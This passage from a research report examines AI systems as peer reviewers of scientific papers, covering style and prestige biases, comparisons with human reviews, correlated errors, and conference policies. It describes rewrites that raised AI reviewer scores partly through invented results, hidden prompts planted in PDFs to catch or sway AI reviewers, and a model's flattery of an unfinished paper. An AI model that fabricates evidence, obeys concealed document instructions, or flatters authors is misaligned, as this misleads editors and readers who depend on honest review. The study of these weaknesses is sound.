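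Published journal articles were harder to improve. A new abstract succeeded for four of 20 *Nature Communications* papers when Gemini was the reviewer and for one when GPT was. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads. They had also already passed peer review.

### Confident and cautious wording

Because rewriting a text changes many things at once, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of style at a time in *Style Over Substance?*. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. One pair of versions differed in how confident the authors sounded. For example, a problem that "poses a clear methodological challenge" in one version "appears challenging" in the other. Another pair imitated native and non-native academic English.

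All six AI reviewers tended to give the confident version a higher score:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Mean scores (confident / cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7 / 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2 / 6.7 |
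| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0 / 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. Some of these differences would have occurred by chance. Its decisions also differed between the native and non-native versions of 16% of papers, but almost equally often in each direction.

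None of the AI reviewers significantly preferred native to non-native style. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who write in a second language, but the non-native versions were grammatical and good enough to publish, so the test could not show how AI reviewers treat language mistakes. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence that people rate the same research lower when its abstract sounds non-native, so AI reviewers may be fairer than people in this respect.

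The effect of confidence seems to come mostly from reviewers penalizing caution. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions (such as "may" and "suggests") per 1,000 words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered scores from all three models tested, whereas removing emphatic words significantly changed only Claude's scores.

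The cautious versions may not have had the same content. Saying that a method "may" improve accuracy is a weaker claim than saying that it does, so a reviewer could reasonably see a smaller contribution. The cautious versions scored lowest of the four on an automatic check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, but their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers ignored the hedging and emphatic expressions.

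*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar penalty using 100 papers from ICLR 2025, with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 as reviewers. Cautious wording lowered scores by an average of 0.39 points. Bold wording also lowered them, by 0.10 points with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT-5.1. Both of these differences are statistically significant, although the study's text describes the scores for bold versions as nearly identical to those for the originals.

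*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment with five AI reviewers. Assertive claims of novelty generally raised the scores they gave and cautious ones generally lowered them, although the effects varied between models.

### Prestige without a change to the paper

Wang and colleagues also added a sentence about the papers' origin to the reviewer's instructions, leaving the papers themselves unchanged. Scores rose by 0.25 points when the sentence named a world-leading laboratory and fell by 0.72 when it named a lesser-known institution. Naming the lesser-known institution lowered the scores of 88% of the papers.

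This effect is larger than any average change from wording in the same study. Unlike a hedge, the label gives no information about the paper's claims or evidence, so a reviewer should ignore it. A conference can largely prevent this by hiding the authors' names and institutions from the AI reviewer, as many already do with human reviewers. No comparable precaution exists for wording, because a reviewer has to read the text.

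### Is better wording a real improvement?

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) points out that authors revise their papers to make them clearer and that reviewers are supposed to reward clarity. It concludes that sensitivity to presentation is not necessarily a fault. The rewritten papers may have deserved higher scores.

Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make a paper more readable, but reply that their rewrites added no experiments, that no author checked the rewrites, and that the rewriting was meant to please an AI reviewer. They add that conferences hold authors responsible for everything in a paper, so unchecked rewriting could lead to plagiarism or misconduct. They also argue that papers would become more alike even if they were clearer. These are good reasons to discourage the practice, but they do not show that the higher scores were undeserved.

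The researchers counted the words that changed. On average, a rewrite added 52.4 hedging words and removed 29.4, and added 33.5 emphatic words such as "strong" and "robust" while removing 23.0. They report these as increases of 78.2% and 45.2%, which could easily mislead because the percentages compare the words added with the words removed, not the totals before and after. The net increase was about 23 hedging words and 10 emphatic ones in an entire paper.

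The counts show that the style changed, but not that these changes raised the scores. Extra hedging is an especially unlikely cause because two other studies found a penalty for it. The added hedging could even improve the paper if the original had exaggerated its results.

The researchers also read five of the rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one rewrite added a section of invented accuracy figures, and another added a theorem without a proof. In those two cases the reviewer may have rewarded fabricated evidence, which is worse than rewarding style. Nobody knows how much of the average gain of 0.45 came from such additions, because the team read only five papers and chose ones with large gains.

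The experiment on abstracts provides better evidence because it left the methods and results untouched. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation. If the new abstracts were merely easier to read, presentation scores would probably have risen most. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the originals when fluency was measured by how well GPT-2 XL, an old language model, could predict the wording. Those written from a summary were slightly less predictable than the originals.

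Wording can be predictable without being clear, however. A good abstract can help a reader see why a result matters, and a higher score for contribution would then be fair. Having human experts rate both versions blind would test much more directly whether the rewriting had improved the papers.

The exaggerated abstracts are easier to judge because claiming more than the evidence supports makes a paper worse. This is essentially the same fault that Dycke and Gurevych planted in their finding edits. A careful reviewer should have lowered the score for it, but Li and colleagues report that this strategy, too, could substantially raise the score.

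### Comparing the effects of errors and wording

Models that can find errors still seem to be influenced by style. GPT-5.5 found 71 of Litvak's 100 errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 60, but both gave higher scores to confident papers than to cautious ones. The difference was only about 0.1 points for GPT-5.5 but 0.4 for Claude.

Errors can have little effect on scores. In Nguyen and Bagci's altered papers, five wrong numbers lowered scores by the equivalent of less than 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, slightly less than the average gain from cosmetic rewriting. A paper with five such errors might therefore score higher than the same paper without them if a model polished only the version with errors.

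That comparison is rough because the two experiments used different reviewers, papers and scoring instructions. Results are hard to compare across the rest of the evidence too, because most of the systems that failed to react to broken logic in 2025 were older than those in the rewriting experiments, and the tests on abstracts mainly used smaller, cheaper models. Dycke and Gurevych did test errors and harmless edits on the same systems, but they did not design the harmless edits to impress reviewers.

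Before adopting an AI reviewer, a conference could test it on real papers, along with a copy of each that contains a serious error and another that has only cosmetic changes. If the errors did not affect the scores much more than the cosmetic changes did, the conference should not use the scores to rank submissions, although the comments might still help a human reviewer find mistakes.

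## How AI reviews compare with human reviews

An AI reviewer that misses errors could still do better than the person who would otherwise review the paper. Several studies from 2026 compare AI and human reviews. In the study most favourable to AI, the AI reviews scored higher than those of well-paid experts on every measure the researchers built. Other studies found that AI scores predict a conference's decisions less well than human scores, and that AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

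### AI reviews against paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 draft papers with 134 human reviews (ten papers had two). University faculty had submitted the drafts to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review papers before they go to a journal. The experts read the whole draft and write at least a page and a half of constructive comments. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. These reviews set a high standard for the AI to match, since most journal reviewers are unpaid and short of time.

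Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. It ranked them overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, communication and sources, and scored each from 0 to 10. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if GPT-5.5 preferred the same review both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

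In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better overall every time. Three former journal editors, who did not know that a model had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. The 87% probably comes from the editors' 26 out of 30.

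An AI judge may favor AI prose or give too much credit to fluent but generic comments. To test this, the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and also compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews still came out ahead in both tests. When GPT-5.5 could also read the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and cited no fabricated sources. A preference for AI writing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

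In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) collects several scholars' objections that almost all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The last objection is the most serious, because an editor from another field could mistake a well-written comment for a correct one. The low rate of incorrect claims partly addresses this concern, but a comment can describe a manuscript accurately and still give bad advice. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

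As Turner notes, the study's results also do not address half of a reviewer's job, which is helping an editor decide what to publish. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AI conference AAAI-26 tested AI reviews on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system ran on GPT-5, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). It assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. Generating all the reviews took less than a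 day and cost less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews included no scores or recommendations.

Authors and committee members could rate both kinds of review on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher on six. These are the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages:

| Criterion | Difference between AI and human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
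| Raising points nobody had considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting better research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

The survey drew 5,834 responses, but participation was voluntary, and different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. This difference probably does not fully explain the preference for AI reviews, since Biswas and colleagues found a weaker version of it among committee members too. Authors also had a reason to resent the human reviews, which came with scores that could get their paper rejected. However, authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected.

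Committee members did not regard the AI reviews as a substitute for human ones. About 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper.

### Comparisons at journals

King and Worthington summarise two comparisons at medical journals that had opposite results. In a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written, and they scored those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria. Both results may be right, because one study compared the points that reviewers raised and the other asked editors to judge quality, and a clear,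 well-organised review can still cover less.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers had access to the papers' code and to outside literature. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored better on aggregate than those of the top-rated human reviewer because they were more often significant and well supported. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored between the top-rated and lowest-rated humans. But all three models made incorrect or unclear criticisms more often than the top-rated human. GPT-5.2's review as a whole matched or beat the top-rated human's on only about half of the papers.

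The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Scientists in the *Nature* study and participants at AAAI-26 found more mistakes in AI reviews than in human reviews, while King and Worthington found far fewer, perhaps because their model was newer. They also checked claims against the manuscript, whereas a scientist can object to a criticism that describes the paper correctly but misunderstands the field.

### AI scores as predictors of decisions

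Baumann and colleagues took 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and one that a detector had classified as AI-generated, and tested how well the average score of each kind predicted acceptance. They measured this by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

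The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores, which means that human scores put about 18% of such pairs in the wrong order and AI scores about 29%. AUC depends only on the order of the papers, so AI reviewers' tendency to give higher scores does not affect it.

The gap probably overstates the difference between one human reviewer and one AI reviewer. AI wrote only about a fifth of ICLR's reviews, so most of these papers would have had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. The people who made the decisions had also read the reviews and may have given less weight to any that looked automated. Finally, a person submitted every AI-generated review and may have chosen its score.

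Baumann and colleagues avoided the last problem by having AI systems write new reviews of 60 papers. As in their rewriting experiment, the AI scores were well above the human ones. They correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.15, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one) but much more strongly with each other (0.49). With 60 papers, chance alone could move a correlation of 0.15 to anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.4, so the exact figure is unreliable.

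Other studies also found AI scores to be weak guides to decisions:

- *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested several ways of using language models to review ICLR papers. Only one was more accurate than rejecting every paper, and only by 0.3 percentage points against the recorded decisions. Rejecting everything is a surprisingly accurate rule, since it is right about 70% of the time at a conference that accepts 30% of papers. But the best method also had a kappa of only 0.112, barely above chance-level agreement.
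- *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers gave higher scores to papers that the conference chose for talks than to those it accepted only as posters. None of the models reproduced this distinction.

AI reviewers vary in severity. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-technology conference that accepted less than 25% of submissions. Four accepted nearly all the manuscripts, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, found four newer models harsher overall when they reviewed 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. About 76% of these AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection, ranging from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another.

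A conference's decisions are an imperfect measure of its papers' quality. Baumann and colleagues cite a NeurIPS 2021 experiment showing that whether a paper is accepted depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. Some of the disagreement between AI scores and conference decisions may therefore come from errors in the decisions. It is less clear why AI scores agree with one another so much more than with human scores.

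### Why shared errors matter

Editors ask several people to review a paper partly so that their mistakes cancel out. If one reviewer is too harsh and another too generous, the average may be about right. But if they all overrate the paper for the same reason, the average is too high, and their agreement makes it look reliable.

Suppose that each of n reviewers gives a score equal to the paper's true quality plus an error. The errors have variance σ², a measure of their size, and any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average score is then

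σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. The average is as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) fully independent reviewers, a number that can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Value of 3 reviewers | Value of 8 reviewers | Limit with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Raising the acceptance threshold can offset reviewers' leniency toward all papers, but not a shared tendency to overrate only some, such as those with confident wording.

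In Baumann and colleagues' results, the AI reviewers agreed strongly with each other but only weakly with people. Strong agreement alone would not be a concern, since perfect reviewers would always agree. If the correlations among AI reviewers and between AI and human reviewers held for every AI reviewer, averaging any number of AI scores would raise the correlation with a human score from 0.15 to at most 0.21.

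*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested panels of AI judges on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine AI judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones, compared with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels. The first five models provided 90% of the benefit.

AI reviews are also repetitive. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude's reviews included the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Reviews of the same paper by different AI systems were also more alike than human reviews, so an author may learn little more from three of them than from one.

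### When AI reviewers form a committee

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (December 2026) reported that nine AI systems, acting as adjudicators, unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected. They had read reviews by other AI systems. When they read the original human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller et al., 2026) re-ran the review process for 1,404 past submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individual AI scores agreed with human reviewers as well as other humans did, much better than Baumann and colleagues' correlation of 0.15 would suggest. But a panel of eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Together, the eight reviews still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers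 had raised.

After the AI reviewers read one another's reviews, their scores became more similar but no closer to human assessments. The researchers tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None of them both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

The adjudicators made other unanimous mistakes too. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human ones. Some of this difference is inevitable because the conference based its decisions on the same human reviews. As Newsroom America points out, the measure of missed weaknesses is also one-sided, because it doesn't count valid concerns that the AI reviewers raised and people overlooked.

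An editor can overrule a panel if one reviewer makes a better argument than the rest. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems do this when acting as conference chair. They used 118 ICLR papers, each with three generic reviews that argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review that argued for it. The AI chairs, which could also read the paper, followed the generic majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

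Some of those chairs would have reached the same conclusion from the paper alone. After accounting for this, the generic reviews changed the outcome by about 17 percentage points on average, and not at all for Claude Opus 5. Instructions to decide independently and to overrule a recommendation based only on a vote count lowered the overall rate from 48% to 28%. In a committee of AI systems, several reviewers that miss a serious flaw may therefore outvote one that spots it.

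### Useful comments and unsound papers

The favourable and unfavourable findings mostly do not conflict, because they concern different abilities. King and Worthington and the AAAI-26 survey measured how helpful comments were, while the studies of ICLR papers measured scores. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, the AI reviewers that Nguyen and Bagci tested usually quoted the wrong numbers planted in a paper, but those numbers lowered the paper's score only slightly more than deleting them altogether did.

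Helpful comments also don't prove that a reviewer won't be misled by an unsound paper. A model could suggest excellent improvements to the analysis of an experiment that never took place. RapidPeer encourages this kind of review because its instructions are to help the author revise, which is sensible advice for honest drafts.

None of the comparisons between human and AI reviews deliberately included fabricated papers or papers with planted errors. Some of the AAAI-26 submissions may have contained invented results, but nobody knows which. Biswas and colleagues tested their system on altered papers, and it found more of the flaws than a simple AI reviewer did, but the test included no human reviewers. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of the 200 published articles, and the four models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

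The best available figure for people is still the *BMJ* reviewers' average of 2.6 major errors found out of nine, or 29%. In Zubeldia and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 found 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, so current models may well be better than people at finding planted errors. But the errors and subjects differed, and the *BMJ* figure may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found three major errors already has enough reason to reject a paper and may not list the rest. An experiment with one error per paper, like Hamroun's, would avoid this problem if people and AI systems reviewed the same copies.

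Even less is known about how often people recognise a fabricated paper. The three doctoral students who struggled to pick out invented tables knew that some were fake, whereas a journal reviewer usually has no such warning.

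## AI reviewing in use at conferences, journals and funders

Reviewers, conference organisers and funders already use AI, sometimes against the rules, and some organisers publish data about it. The data can show how many reviewers use AI, how well the rules work and which bad papers were caught, but not how many unsound papers got through, because nobody knows which submissions were unsound. Organisers could learn more by planting flawed papers, but they rarely do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

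### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. ICLR makes its reviews public, so the company could run all of them through its detector, EditLens. Emi (2025) explains in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that EditLens sorts texts into five classes: fully human-written, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

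Reviews that people wrote without AI probably account for very little of the 21%. Emi also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that this control set had more than 10,000 reviews and that the detector marked only 12 as edited by AI at all. Even with no false "fully AI-generated" labels in 10,000 reviews, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 23 wrong labels at ICLR 2026.

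Human reviews polished with AI are a bigger problem, since ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar. Saha, Juneja and colleagues took 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models polish them, expand their main points or write new reviews from scratch (*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, 2026). Pangram's detector caught 98.3% of the reviews AI wrote from scratch and flagged none of the untouched human ones, but it labelled 3.1% of the polished human reviews as AI.

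Even if every ICLR reviewer had used AI to polish their reviews, an error rate of 3.1% would produce only about 2,350 wrong labels, or 3 of the 21 percentage points. The rate could be higher, because Saha and colleagues found that careless polishing prompts let the model add content, and the detector then labelled more of the results as AI. Some reviewers may also have noted their own criticisms and had a model write them up. The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of reviews that are mostly AI text, but the share in which AI also made the judgment is unknown and probably lower.

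*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that the reviews labelled as AI-generated scored papers about one point higher on average. They also focused less on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce or scale up the work. Emi takes the higher scores as a sign that reviewers let AI do the judging as well as the writing. That may be right, but reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who put little effort into a review may be both more likely to use it and more lenient.

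### A submission with invented references

Human reviewers at ICLR 2026 caught some bad papers. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a submission called "BrainMIND", which promised an interpretable map of brain activity. Its reference list included nonexistent titles and co-authors with placeholder names such as "Jane Doe". One reviewer pointed out the obvious use of a language model and recommended a strong reject. The authors corrected the references but withdrew the paper after further errors emerged.

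The name "Jane Doe" makes an invented reference unusually easy to spot, and anyone can check a reference by searching for its title. Reviewers still miss invented references, including those in the 53 accepted NeurIPS papers that Ansari describes. The "Jane Doe" case also doesn't show whether the paper's experiments were sound.

The Decoder also reports that researchers withdrew a paper on fine-tuning after four rejections and accused the reviewers of using AI instead of reading it. They said the reviews asked for experiments and details that were already in the paper. Human reviewers make this mistake too, so it does not prove that AI wrote the reviews.

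ICLR responded to such complaints by using AI-detection tools to flag suspicious papers and reviews. Because the tools can be wrong, the organisers promised to act only if a senior committee member found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. The penalties included rejecting the papers of reviewers who had posted very poor reviews. ICLR's announcement did not include an error rate for this screening. Baumann and colleagues also list ICLR 2026 as a conference that used language models to screen papers before review, and complain that conferences rarely disclose such automation.

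ICLR has since added a safeguard that does not depend on detection. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI on a review to disclose this and also submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. Organisers can then compare the two versions.

### ICML's two policies

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. For its 2026 conference, which received 24,661 submissions, it introduced two policies. The conservative policy kept the ban. The permissive policy allowed reviewers to use a model to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to ask it for a summary or for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred.

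To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. Software chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. A person also checked every match. The organisers estimated the probability of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers of their own. ICML rejected 497 papers to punish the reviewers' conduct, regardless of the papers' quality.

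The trap catches only careless users, mainly those who give a model the PDF and paste its answer into the review form. Other evidence suggests that far more reviewers broke the rules:

| Measure | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught by the hidden phrases | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported using a language model, in an anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
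| Reviews that Pangram's detector did not label human-written (reviewers assigned to a policy at random) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to at least one use the policy did not allow. The survey probably underestimates rule-breaking, because participation was voluntary and the organisers excluded people they had already caught. The detector's figures include reviews that were only partly AI-written, and come from reviewers who had said they would accept either policy. The true share of conservative-policy reviewers who used AI may therefore lie between the survey's figure and the detector's.

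### Did the ICML policy change decisions?

Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML, moving a random 10% of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the conservative policy and 26.5% of those under the permissive one, a difference easily explained by chance. Average scores were also almost identical, at 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of the extra length.

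These results cast some doubt on the idea that AI assistance explains the higher scores at ICLR. The detector labelled 58.8% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the conservative policy and 37.0% for the rest, a gap of about 22 percentage points. One point on ICLR's ten-point scale corresponds to roughly half a point on ICML's. If AI involvement raised ICML scores by that half point, the average under the permissive policy should have been about 0.11 points higher. The observed difference was about 0.01, and with this many papers the true difference is unlikely to exceed 0.05.

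But the policy may have mostly affected mild uses such as polishing. Both policies banned letting AI write the whole review, and the experiment did not isolate the reviewers who did so. It also didn't measure how accurate the reviews were, so it can't show whether either policy let more unsound papers through.

### Rejecting papers because AI wrote them

NeurIPS went further than ICLR and rejected some papers largely because of a detector's score. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint instead of reporting new technical results, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes to the text. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it had rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the total, and had asked for evidence, such as a version history, that another 123 complied with the rule.

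Pangram's software divides a paper into short passages and reports the share it classifies as AI-generated. The chairs rejected 77 papers solely because this share was at least 90%. They rejected the other 101 because of a lower share combined with other evidence, such as an author's statement that they had not used AI. As a control, they ran the software on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, and none reached 50%. They also tested specific uses of AI, such as proofreading and rewriting, but only on passages from ten papers.

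The chairs argue that AI text is often slick and can depart from what the authors meant, so reviewers have to check it. That is a reasonable argument for the rule, but a high AI score is not evidence that a paper's reasoning is unsound.

### Other tools and unfinished experiments

AAAI-26 gave every paper in full review an official AI review, but most conferences have chosen more limited uses. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, an AI system commented on reviews instead of papers, and 27% of the reviewers who received its feedback revised their reviews. Before the 2026 submission deadline, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers. Reviewers never saw this feedback, so it could not directly affect decisions, but it may have helped authors improve weak papers or merely polish them.

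Much less is known about journals, most of which keep their reviews confidential. Verma cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI in Peer Review* describes a tool from the Institute of Physics' publishing arm that compares reviews with one another. The publisher tried it on about 500,000 reviews. Neither source shows how often AI helped a journal catch a bad paper or led it to accept one.

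Two experiments from 2026 should provide better evidence on AI reviewing. For each paper, NeurIPS planned to randomly assign participating reviewers to work alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance on using it. Area chairs would assess the reviews without knowing how each one was produced. At EMNLP, a conference on language technology, researchers are comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026). Neither project appears to have published results by early December 2026. Neither design mentions planted errors or fabricated papers, so the results may not show how often unsound work passes review.

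### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference with AI authors and reviewers, received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three AI models scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 highest-scoring papers without seeing the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

The three models differed greatly in severity, although the organisers had given them the same instructions, which were tuned on past ICLR papers. GPT-5's average score was 2.30, Claude's 3.0 and Gemini's 4.23. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.73 points, about three times as much as GPT-5's. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* illustrates Gemini's flattery with a paper that the model called "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer noted that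 the experiments looked unfinished, or that the authors had reported only the favourable results.

As in the experiments with planted errors, the AI reviewers were better at detecting contradictions within a paper. In one case, all three flagged a mismatch between the abstract and the content, and in another, a reviewer found two different values for the same statistic.

The organisers built a separate system to check references instead of relying on the reviewers. It searched the web for every work cited in the 253 papers, which were written mainly by AI. In 142 papers (56%), it could not match at least one reference. Some of the unmatched references may be real but obscure works. Still, the result shows that a simple search could find a common fault in these papers. The organisers do not report how many of the problems the AI reviewers noticed, so the figure does not measure what the reviewers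 missed.

Some manuscripts have also carried concealed text aimed at AI reviewers, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November.

Nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away, because no human expert reviewed the 174 that scored below 4. The bad papers they let through are also hard to count. The experts judged the papers that passed, but the organisers did not have them repeat the experiments.

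### Grant proposals

If grant applicants write that their method will halve the error rate, the reviewer has no table of results to check the claim against. The reviewer has to judge whether the plan is plausible, the budget reasonable and the team capable. Earlier publications and pilot data can be checked, but the applicants choose what to emphasise. Unless the funder also interviews them, most of the case for the project is their own writing.

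The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening algorithm, once a pilot, is now part of its process, according to Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment*. In one round, according to a summary of Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, three algorithms trained on successful past applications flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to win funding. Two people checked the flagged proposals and reinstated 46, and the foundation rejected the other 76 without specialist review.

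The human check matters, since it overturned 38% of the algorithms' suggestions. Of the 638 proposals that went on to specialists, 34 (about 5%) received funding. At that rate, about four of the 76 rejected proposals would have been funded. The real number is probably lower because two people had agreed that they were weak, but nobody can be sure without specialist reviews. An algorithm trained on past winners could also favour proposals that read like them. A polished but unsound proposal that passes the screening still has to convince the specialists before it is funded.

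Few funders seem to use AI in this way. The Research on Research Institute, which works with funders to study how they operate, covers five cases in its handbook *Funding by Algorithm*, and only the one from "la Caixa" involves scoring proposals before review. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, uses machine learning to match proposals with reviewers.

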